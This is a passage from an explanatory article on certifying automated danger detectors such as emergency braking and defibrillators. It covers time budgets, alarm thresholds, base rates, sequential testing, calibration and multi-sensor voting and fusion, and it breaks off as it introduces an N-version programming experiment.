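# Certifying automated anomaly detectors for time-critical decisions

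## What these detectors do, and what it means to certify one

An automated anomaly detector uses sensor data to determine whether a dangerous condition is present, then triggers an action or an alarm. A smoke alarm is a simple example, and the people in the building have to work out what to do when it sounds. The detectors that are hard to approve have to act within seconds, often before a person could step in, and they can do harm both by acting and by failing to act.

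An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decides whether an electric shock would help. An implanted defibrillator makes the same decision from inside the patient's chest, with nobody else involved. Automatic emergency braking slows a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too lightly or not at all. Airborne collision avoidance tracks nearby aircraft and orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A protection relay on a power grid measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it finds a fault, usually within a fraction of a second.

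These detectors are already common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have met a pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. Many detectors contain a learned component, such as a neural network, which engineers fitted to data instead of writing out its behaviour as rules. Before any detector goes into service, somebody has to judge that the evidence for it is good enough.

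### From a sensor reading to an action

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a small braking system with a simple decision rule. A radar measures the distance to an object and the speed at which the gap is closing. Software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if nothing changes. It then computes a score for the patch of the camera image around the radar's target. Scoring the patch takes about 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 milliseconds for the full image. The system sends a brake command if the score reaches a set value, the object is between 3 and 25 m away, and the time to collision minus 1.0 s is below 2.5 s.

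Most detectors turn sensor readings into a score, a number that rises with the evidence of danger, and act when the score reaches a set level, called the operating threshold. Many designs also require confirmation before acting, either from another sensor or from a second check of the same signal a moment later. In the radar system, the camera provides this confirmation. Confirmation prevents some mistakes, so designers accept the delay it adds.

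It can also make sense for a detector to wait when the evidence is already strong. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of cars that receive radio messages from other vehicles, uses a rule under which the car brakes only when the predicted crash point is within its stopping distance and the time to collision is no more than a limit such as 2 s. Without the time limit, a fast car would brake very early, when the situation is more likely to change on its own.

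A missed detection occurs when the danger is present and the detector does not respond in time, so a correct but late response counts as a miss. A false alarm is a response when the danger is absent. A nuisance alarm is a response that is correct by the detector's own rule but useless or unwelcome in the situation, such as when a car brakes for a parked van that its driver is already steering around. Some designs avoid this by delaying braking until the driver can no longer swerve out of the way. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) replays recorded crashes in simulation and lists that delay among the reasons automatic brakes act too late.

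A detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it recognises, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. If a defibrillator recognises 190 of 200 rhythms that need a shock and withholds a shock for 980 of 1,000 that do not, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 98%. Raising the operating threshold improves specificity but lowers sensitivity, and the best setting depends on how rare the danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

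The acceptance threshold, by contrast, is the pass mark a detector must reach to be approved. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for emergency braking in cars and vans, sets a clear one. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces it in full. A passenger car that approaches a stationary car at 40 km/h must stop without touching it. At 60 km/h, it can pass even if it hits the stationary car at up to 35 km/h.

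Those pass marks apply only under stated conditions. The road must be flat and dry, the light at least 1,000 lux (an overcast day), and the car ahead unobstructed and within 0.2 m of straight ahead, with no heavy rain, dense fog or snow. A detector's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and a sensitivity figure means little without it. The regulation forbids the system to deactivate when conditions are worse than those listed, which is sensible because weak braking in the rain is better than none. As a result, cars are driven much of the time in conditions that the pass marks don't cover.

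### The time budget of a braking car

A detector's time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. For a car, that last moment depends on stopping distance. At 60 km/h, a car covers 16.7 m each second. If it brakes at a steady 8 m/s², it stops in about 17.4 m (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.04 s, so braking has to start about 1.0 s before the car would otherwise crash.

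A deceleration of 8 m/s² assumes a good road. UN Regulation 152 counts a dry road as good if it permits 9 m/s², and it requires the system to command at least 5 m/s². At 5 m/s², the car needs 27.8 m to stop, so the last moment to start braking is earlier, at 1.67 s before impact.

The system then needs time to process the sensor data and build up brake pressure. An allowance of 0.3 s is slightly optimistic, because *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) gives 170 milliseconds for sensing the need to brake and another 200 for the braking step. The car travels 5 m in 0.3 s. If a person is to have a veto before the brakes act, they also need time to notice the request, understand it and respond. A reasonable working figure for this is 1.5 s, in which the car travels another 25 m.

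| Latest moment for | Time before impact | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the driver, if a veto is to come before braking | 2.84 s | 47 m |
| The detector's decision | 1.34 s | 22 m |
| Start of braking | 1.04 s | 17 m |

If the detector prompts the driver at the moment it has to decide, 1.34 s before impact, the driver's answer arrives 0.16 s after the car has hit the obstacle at the full 60 km/h. Prompting earlier helps only if the detector has enough information earlier. Under the 2 s limit in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*, the driver would have 0.66 s to answer before the detector must decide. The radar and camera system, which ignores anything beyond 25 m, would leave 0.16 s. A system could prompt the driver at 47 m, but drivers approaching a queue at traffic lights pass that point every day already intending to brake,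 so nearly all the prompts would be a nuisance.

The 1.5 s figure is not very firm, and published figures vary widely on both sides of it. The 2021 review gives 0.7 s for a human driver to notice the need to brake and respond, which is still longer than 0.66 s. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) measured how long people took to take back control from a self-driving car, a harder task than saying no, and found an average of 2.63 s when they expected the request. Its figure of 3.55 s for unexpected requests is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the measured average by a correction factor of 1.35. If a response took 3.55 s, the system would have to ask 4.9 s ahead, at a distance of 82 m.

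Part of the spread in response times comes from how they are measured. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure a response. Drivers may also choose not to brake as soon as they could. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) discusses data from traffic lights turning yellow, in which drivers farther from the light took longer to brake, probably because they saw no hurry. Observed response times can therefore overstate the time people need to respond.

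Regulators ask for a way to interrupt the braking rather than a veto over it. Under UN Regulation 152, a driver must be able to stop the braking by a positive action such as flooring the accelerator. When the car is closing on a car ahead too fast to avoid a collision, the system must also warn the driver at least 0.8 s before it brakes, if it can predict the collision that early. With a 0.8 s warning, a driver who needs 1.5 s to react will respond 0.7 s into the braking, when a car slowing at 8 m/s² has already lost 20 km/h. The driver has an override, which is a way to stop, reverse or disable the machine's action, but it comes too late to prevent the consequences of a wrong decision. The detector therefore has to be right without the driver's help, and the evidence that it will be has to exist before the car is sold.

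The deadline at the end of the time budget is less strict than the table suggests, because braking late still reduces the damage. A car that starts to brake 0.69 s before impact hits the obstacle at 35 km/h, the maximum impact speed allowed under the UN pass mark.

### Who approves what

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts a standard definition of certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Type approval of cars fits this definition well. Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and a description of the braking system's design to a Technical Service, the body that runs the tests. If the vehicle meets the requirements, an approval authority grants an approval that covers every vehicle of that type.

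Cars sold in the United States do not fit the definition. The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30115*, forbids it to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but does not approve the cars. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* (2013), the agency buys new cars from dealers, has contractors test them, and investigates apparent failures, which can end in a recall. NHTSA also holds that the test procedures in its standards govern its own testing, so a manufacturer has some freedom in how it determines that its cars meet the standards.

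Type approval can keep a bad design off the road, while the American system mostly catches one after sale. The difference matters less for rare failures, since neither a short track test nor tests of a few purchased cars are likely to reveal them. Both systems also depend on a standard that the technology can meet. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made emergency braking compulsory on new light vehicles from September 2029. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency proposed in November 2026 to delay the requirement until 2031 because 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking.

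Elsewhere the approver is usually an outsider. Makers of industrial protection equipment often hire an independent assessment body, a private firm that checks the design and development process against a standard and issues a certificate. Aviation authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, approve aircraft and their equipment before they fly, and examine both how the software performs and how the company developed it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews defibrillators before they are sold in the United States, and private organisations designated by governments do so in the European Union.

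The independent bodies that assess industrial protection equipment usually work with safety integrity levels (SILs), a scale of required reliability from 1 to 4 in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Aviation and the car industry have their own standards and scales. The University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 development*, a set of lecture slides, defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety function does its job under the stated conditions within a stated period. For a function that rarely has to act, the level limits the chance of failure when it is needed. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives this limit as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 at SIL 3, and ten times lower at SIL 4. For a function in constant use, the level limits failures per hour, to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. By comparison, a detector with 95% sensitivity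 misses one dangerous case in 20, and would reach only SIL 1 if each miss counted as a failure on demand. The scale is also less suited to machines whose response can itself be dangerous. The Edinburgh slides describe functions that move a system into a safe state, as when a valve shuts in a chemical plant, but full braking on a motorway or a shock to a healthy heart can cause harm. A detector that triggers such a response therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed detections.

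### Why a learned component is harder to approve

Conventional software approval relies on tracing. Under DO-178, the aviation software standard, a developer links every line of code to a written requirement and every requirement to code, to show that the software implements all the requirements and contains no unnecessary code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) explains why this method fails for neural networks. The code that runs a network is short and generic. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. An assessor can therefore read all the code and numbers and still not know whether the network will recognise an aircraft against a bright cloud.

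Gariel and colleagues, engineers at the aviation company Xwing, compare two ways to spot another aircraft. Engineers understand the physics of each step in a radar, so they can build the case for the detector from the bottom up. With a camera and a neural network, light and weather change the picture in more ways than anyone can model, so engineers have to build the case from the top down by training the network, freezing it, and measuring how often it is right. The requirements are then maximum rates of false alarms and missed detections, both overall and in particular situations such as poor light or a very close aircraft.

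That moves much of the burden from the code to the data. Tambon and colleagues likewise argue that the specification of a learned system has to include its training data and learning process. Gariel and colleagues want the final test to use a separate certification dataset, ideally collected by an independent party, that covers the whole operational design domain. Good results on that dataset are supposed to imply good results in flight. Aviation authorities are drafting rules for this kind of argument, but the inference is statistical and only as good as the match between the recorded cases and those the detector will encounter.

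## Choosing the alarm threshold: rarity, cost and delay

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and matured in the 1950s, gives a rule for choosing a detector's operating threshold.

### Two overlapping distributions

Dangerous situations tend to produce higher scores than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, a sign of glaucoma. In its invented figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Any threshold in that range will misclassify some patients.

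Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, model detector scores as two bell curves, centred on 0 for harmless cases and 2 for dangerous ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 catches 84% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases. At 2.5, false alarms fall below 1%, but the detector catches only 31% of dangers. At −0.5, it catches 99% of dangers but flags 69% of harmless cases.

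The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, while improving the curve requires better sensors, better software or more time. The area under the curve, here 0.92, is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one. It is a popular summary of accuracy but a poor basis for approval, because it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

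The best point on the curve depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given score is when danger is present than when it is absent. In the bell-curve example, a score of 1 is equally probable either way, and a score of 2.5 is about 20 times more probable under danger. The rule is to act when

likelihood ratio > (probability of no danger / probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

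The rule is to choose whichever option, acting or holding back, has the lower expected cost. The expected cost of acting is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the probability that there is no danger given the score, and the expected cost of holding back is the cost of a miss multiplied by the probability that there is. Both probabilities come from Bayes' theorem.

Suppose danger is present in one decision in a million and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An alarm is then justified only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 1,000. In the bell-curve example, that puts the threshold at 4.45, where a single reading catches fewer than 1% of dangers. The best policy for this detector is therefore almost never to act on one reading, even though its area under the ROC curve is a respectable 0.92.

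The rule assumes that both score distributions are known, including the far tails where thresholds for rare dangers lie. It also assumes a known and stable base rate, meaning the share of decisions in which danger is present. It minimises average cost, so any extra aversion to catastrophe must be included in the cost of a miss. In the simple form above, correct decisions cost nothing. Kaivanto and Steel give a fuller version that replaces the cost of a miss with the difference in cost between a miss and a correct alarm. If braking can no longer prevent much damage, a correct alarm is hardly better than a miss, so the detector should require stronger evidence before it acts. Finally, the rule treats each decision as isolated, with nothing to gain from waiting, which is false for a detector that decides ten times a second.

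### When danger is rare

Suppose a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, and one decision in a million is again dangerous. Out of 100 million decisions, the detector flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is true. Perfect sensitivity would add only one true alarm, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would make one alarm in 11 true.

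In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the same arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on a computer network. The hypothetical network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are true if the detector catches every intrusive record, and 58% are true if it catches only 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are true even if the detector catches every intrusive record.

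The problem also affects physical detectors. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* concludes that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a luggage scanner that catches 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags would produce 5 million false alarms for each true one.

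Even if only one alarm in a hundred is true, acting on all of them is better than ignoring all of them if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. This calculation works best for a machine that acts by itself, since people tend to respond less readily to alarms that are usually false.

The percentages also don't show how often a detector decides. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so a specificity of 99.99% means 3.6 false alarms an hour if errors are independent. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about 1,300 a year. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would require a rate of about one in 36 million decisions. An acceptance threshold is better stated per hour or per kilometre, because a threshold per decision is easy to misread.

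### Errors that come in runs

Independence is a poor assumption for readings a tenth of a second apart, because a car at 60 km/h moves only 1.7 m between them and its camera records nearly the same image. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for the perception software in automated cars, distinguishes two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from one reading to the next, but an error caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface will recur in every reading.

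This changes both the number of false alarms and the harm each one does. If the 3.6 false readings an hour come in runs of 36, the car has one false alarm every ten hours, lasting 3.6 s. A single false reading that brakes the car at 8 m/s² for 0.1 s slows it by 3 km/h, which a following driver may not notice. Longer errors can do more harm. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated in *MTBF Model for AVs* that if a false alarm caused hard braking for one second at 130 km/h on a motorway, it could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 m away.

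Repeated readings add little protection when misses come in runs. If errors were independent, a detector with 99% sensitivity would miss five readings in a row once in ten billion times. But if the other car's paint causes the misses, all five readings fail together, and the chance is closer to one in a hundred.

Error rates per reading cannot distinguish one long miss from many short ones. Oboril and colleagues point out that, over 1,000 camera frames, one miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate as 100 misses lasting five frames each. They also ran a lidar (laser scanner) detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving, and it had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. That is 12 errors an hour if each frame counts as an error, but two an hour if each miss counts once.

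*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested the effect of missed detections by simulating an automated car following another vehicle. Collisions became less common as the share of successful detections rose to about 75%, and further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. An assessor should therefore ask how many errors a detector makes and how long they last.

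### What waiting buys

If errors are at least partly independent, a detector can become more accurate by taking more readings. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to reach a given accuracy with as few readings as possible. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the readings' log-likelihood ratios. The detector acts when the total reaches an upper boundary, dismisses the danger when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading.

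If the designer accepts a miss rate β and a false-alarm rate α, the boundaries are approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)). For 99% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, they are 9.2 and −4.6. In the bell-curve example, each reading adds 2 to the total on average when danger is present and subtracts 2 when it is absent, so it takes about five readings to confirm a danger and about three to dismiss one. A test with a fixed number of readings needs ten to achieve the same error rates. At ten readings a second, Wald's method saves about half a second when danger is present, or 8 m of travel at 60 km/h.

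Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. Some sequences can still take much longer than average, so a detector with a deadline also needs a rule for what to do if time runs out before the total reaches either boundary.

Wald's test also assumes that the danger is present from the start or absent throughout. A detector in service usually monitors a harmless scene for hours before something goes wrong. The cumulative-sum detector handles this by adding up the same logarithms but never letting the total fall below zero. Without that floor, hours of quiet driving would build up a large negative total that the evidence of a real danger would first have to cancel.

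The cumulative-sum detector raises an alarm when its total reaches a threshold h. The average number of readings between false alarms is at least eʰ, while the delay in detecting a real danger grows only in proportion to h. In the bell-curve example, an h of 17.4 keeps false alarms below one per 1,000 hours, and detection takes about nine readings. Each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 0.12 s to the detection delay. This is a very good trade-off, but it depends on the readings being independent.

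Many designs use a simpler method and act when m of the last n readings exceed the threshold. If errors are independent, requiring two out of three raises the example detector's sensitivity from 99% to 99.97% and cuts the probability of a false alarm from one in 10,000 to about three in 100 million.

The braking car from the previous section has little time to wait for repeated readings. At 60 km/h, with sensors that detect objects at 25 m, it has only 0.16 s to decide. Suppose it takes a reading every 0.1 s, starting at exactly 25 m, and brakes once a set number of consecutive readings agree. The table compares independent errors with a case in which each false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

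| Readings that must agree | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, errors in runs | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 an hour | 1.8 an hour | Stops in time |
| 2 | 1 in 2,800 hours | 0.9 an hour | Stops in time |
| 3 | 1 in 28 million hours | 0.45 an hour | 12 km/h |
| 4 | 1 in 280 billion hours | 0.23 an hour | 22 km/h |

The second reading fits into the spare time, so it is worth taking under either assumption. The third arrives 0.04 s too late. If errors are independent, two readings already give a low false-alarm rate, and the benefit of a third doesn't justify a collision. If errors come in runs, even four readings leave a false alarm every four or five hours, so taking more readings within the available time can't solve the problem. The designer needs a second sensor with different weaknesses, or one with a longer range.

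All four settings would meet the UN impact speed limit of 35 km/h at 60 km/h, so the manufacturer can decide how to make this trade-off. Longer range also has a drawback, because earlier alerts are more often unnecessary, as Jones explains for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*.

### Noise models and confidence scores

These calculations all require knowing how often a harmless scene produces a high score. For some radars, engineers can derive this rate from physics, and the constant-false-alarm-rate algorithm uses it to set the threshold.

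A radar divides the space in front of it into cells and measures the power returned from each. In a common model, noise power follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that noise alone exceeds a level T is e^(−T/μ), where μ is the average noise power. A false-alarm rate of one in a million per cell requires a threshold of 13.8 times μ. The radar estimates μ from neighbouring cells and scales the threshold with it, so the false-alarm rate stays the same even if the noise doubles everywhere. Because the estimate is uncertain, keeping that rate with 16 neighbouring cells requires raising the multiplier from 13.8 to about 22.

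An assessor can check each step of this argument and see where it would fail. At the edge of a rain shower, for instance, the noise in a cell might be twice the level estimated from its neighbours. With the multiplier of 13.8, this raises the false-alarm rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. The derivation also covers only noise. A metal plate in the road produces a real reflection, so a noise model can't predict how often a car will brake for one.

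A neural network's confidence score usually runs from 0 to 1, like a probability, but it isn't based on a comparable model. Training doesn't guarantee that a harmless scene will score above 0.99 only once in a million times. Gariel and colleagues warn that a network's output can change suddenly between nearly identical images. Engineers have to find out what the scores mean by comparing them with known outcomes.

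A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of danger, so that nine out of ten cases with a score of 0.9 are dangerous. To check this, engineers group test cases by score and count the dangerous ones in each group. If the scores are off, they can fit a correction on separate data. A correction that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so it doesn't make the detector better at telling danger from safety. But it does let engineers set the threshold directly from how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.01.

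Calibration on one set of cases may not hold for another. Suppose half the test cases were dangerous, and a score of 0.99 correctly meant a 99% probability of danger. If danger is present in only one in a million decisions in service, the same score means a probability of about one in 10,000. Engineers can correct for this if only the base rate has changed, but they need new data if the scenes look different, for instance because of snow.

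### Who sets the cost ratio

Every alarm threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody chose that weighting. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022), in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, describe classifiers that label a new case by a majority vote among the most similar training cases. If the vote shares are read as probabilities, a simple majority gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, which would be unsuitable for a defibrillator.

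Swets and colleagues argue for stating the costs openly, because critics can then challenge them and improve the decision. They concede that officials and professionals dislike doing so. They write that no court has ever put a number on how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns violent. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, adds that health-care decision makers may not even know how many false alarms they accept to avoid one miss, so it is unclear whether patients would agree with that ratio.

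Deciding whose losses should count is harder. Kaivanto and Steel discuss a ratio for tuberculosis screening, published in 1971, in which a false alarm counted 1/400 as much as a miss. The ratio came from questioning a physician, and the factors considered included the physician's own self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. A patient, a hospital and an insurer might each give a different figure. With automatic braking, the driver, the pedestrian in front and the motorist behind have different interests, and only the driver is the manufacturer's customer.

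The base rate can matter more than the ratio. Kaivanto and Steel applied the same 1/400 ratio to three populations, using a hypothetical test. The best threshold for each caught 14% of cases in the United States, 40% in Romania and 96% in a Zambian province where the disease was much more common. They argue that using a general-population threshold for a high-risk group, such as prisoners, in effect values the lives of its members less.

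Whether a false alarm is dangerous depends on how the system responds to it. Gharib and colleagues assume that only misses cause accidents directly, while false alarms mainly make a system less available and usable. That is reasonable for their example, software that detects hackers in a car's internal network, if it responds by cutting the outside connection. It is a bad assumption for a detector that responds with full braking or an electric shock. Buyers of cockpit warning systems made a similar mistake, according to Swets and colleagues, by commonly specifying a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly.

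Another response is to limit one kind of error and minimise the other, which is called the Neyman–Pearson approach. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules that respect a given false-alarm limit, a threshold on the likelihood ratio has the highest detection rate. The cost rule also uses a threshold on this ratio, so the two approaches differ only in how they set it. The limit can also apply to misses. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) applies it to whichever error is worse, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy.

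There is a good case for limiting false alarms first when a detector acts by itself against a rare danger. This doesn't require people to agree on the value of a life or know exactly how rare the danger is. Harmless situations are also plentiful, so engineers can measure false alarms much sooner than misses.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) explains that a threshold that just meets the false-alarm limit on sample data has a substantial chance of exceeding it in the whole population. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) gives a formula for that risk when engineers set the threshold using separate harmless cases. In the simplest version, they set it at the highest score among m such cases, and the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α is then at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident of meeting a 5% limit, they need 59 cases. For a limit of one in 10,000, they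 need about 30,000. The cases must be independent, so 30,000 readings from 50 minutes of continuous driving, taken at ten a second, would not be enough.

Setting a false-alarm limit still involves a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the bell-curve example, a limit of one in 10,000 puts the threshold at 3.72. If danger is present in one decision in a million, that threshold is best only if a miss is about 4,300 times as harmful as a false alarm. It also catches only 4% of dangers on a single reading, so a detector could meet the limit and still be nearly useless. A regulator that sets a false-alarm limit should also set a minimum sensitivity that the detector must reach within the time budget. Trials can replace some of the guesswork about harms with measured outcomes, as in one that randomly assigned patients with implanted defibrillators to different thresholds.

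## Combining several sensors: voting, fusion and shared faults

When one sensor's errors come in runs, the remedy is to add a second sensor with different weaknesses. The designer must then decide what the detector should do when the two disagree.

### Voting

A sensor and the software that turns its readings into a decision form a channel. The simplest way to combine channels is to let them vote. A one-out-of-two detector acts if either channel reports danger, a two-out-of-two detector acts only if both do, and a two-out-of-three detector acts if at least two do.

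Suppose each channel gives a false alarm in a share p of harmless cases, independently of the others. With two channels, both are wrong with probability p², and at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². With three channels, exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³, so at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³.

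The two-channel formulas swap for misses, because a one-out-of-two detector misses a danger only if both channels miss it. The table assumes that each channel gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases and misses 5% of dangers.

| Scheme | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1% | 5% |
| One out of two | 2% | 0.25% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

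One-out-of-two voting reduces missed detections, while two-out-of-two voting reduces false alarms. The braking system in which a camera must confirm the radar's target uses two-out-of-two voting, so it brakes falsely less often but misses more real targets. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single channel, but it needs a third channel.

The voting scheme also affects the delay. A one-out-of-two detector can act as soon as either channel reports danger, while a two-out-of-two detector has to wait until both do.

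### Faults that hit every channel

A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several supposedly independent channels at once. The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's faults strikes all the channels together and that the rest are independent. The false-alarm rate of a two-out-of-three detector is then about

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

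With p at 1% and β at 5%, the shared part is 0.05% and the independent part is 0.027%. The total is about 0.08%, more than twice the figure without shared faults. The shared part makes up nearly two thirds of the total.

Adding channels reduces only the false alarms caused by independent errors. If all errors were independent, moving from two-out-of-three to three-out-of-five voting would cut the false alarm rate thirtyfold, to 0.001%. With a β of 5%, the same change cuts the rate only from 0.077% to 0.051%, and no number of extra channels can bring it below 0.05%. Halving β would reduce the rate about as much as adding the two sensors.

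The model is crude because it gives the same rate of shared failures for every voting scheme. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications* corrects this with a factor that depends on the scheme. Finding a value for β is a bigger difficulty, and the value has often come from expert judgement.

For a better estimate of β, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. Among 2,239 gas detectors, they found 74 dangerous failures that no automatic check had revealed, 20 of them in common-cause events. They suggested a β of 15% for both gas and fire detectors, about twice the 7% given in an industry handbook. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) have since updated the values in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*. A β of 15% would raise the two-out-of-three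 figure above to 0.17%, although the field data concern detectors that failed to respond and provide little information about false alarms.

The causes were often mundane. The readings on four gas detectors had frozen without raising an alarm, and staff discovered this by chance. An error in a test procedure left at least one detector, and possibly about ten more, wrongly calibrated. Adding another detector of the same type, maintained by the same procedure, would not have prevented either problem.

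### Adding up the evidence

Voting discards information about how strong each channel's evidence is. Fusion keeps that information, and for independent sensors the best method is to add their log-likelihood ratios, as Wald's test does for successive readings.

In the bell-curve example, the summing detector adds 2x − 2 to its total for each sensor score x. Scores of 3 and 0.5 contribute 4 and −1, for a total of 3. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the detector acts when the total exceeds 2.6, so it would act here. A two-out-of-two vote with the same limit requires both scores to exceed 1.28, so the score of 0.5 would prevent action. With this limit, a single sensor catches 37% of dangers, one-out-of-two voting 49%, two-out-of-two voting 58% and summing 69%.

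Summing is also vulnerable to shared errors, because it counts them twice. If the noise in the two sensors has a correlation of 0.6, the threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate for independent noise gives 3.3%.

Before combining evidence from two sensors, the software must establish that both have detected the same object. It keeps a track for each object, a running estimate of its position and speed, and predicts where the object should be when the next detection arrives. A detection close enough to the prediction updates the track, and one too far away starts a new track. Suppose the limit is 2 m and the vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h. If camera data arrive 0.2 s late without a correct time stamp, the software places a stationary car 3.3 m from its radar position. It then tracks the car as two objects, each detected by only one sensor, and under a rule that requires confirmation by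 both sensors, the vehicle would not brake for either.

Late fusion combines the decisions or scores of separate detectors. Early fusion feeds the raw data from all the sensors into one network. Many current designs fall in between, merging features that separate networks have extracted. Early fusion can use evidence too faint for any one sensor to report, but it needs data from all the sensors for the same moment, so it has to wait for the slowest one. Waiting up to 0.1 s for a sensor that reports ten times a second would use more than half of the 0.16 s that the braking car at 60 km/h has to spare.

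Some results suggest that late fusion is less accurate than merging the sensors' features. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. A detector using only lidar scored 65.5, late fusion with a camera scored 66.7, and four networks that merge features scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in ways other than how they fuse.

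Late fusion is much easier to assess because an assessor can test each channel separately and then examine the rule that combines them. According to Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, a single network that fuses all the sensors can only be tested directly, as a whole. Cao and colleagues add that in such a network, learned weights determine how much each sensor counts, and nobody can query them before deployment. Testing the channels separately is much less useful, however, if they fail together.

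### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. Engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using a danger detector that had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

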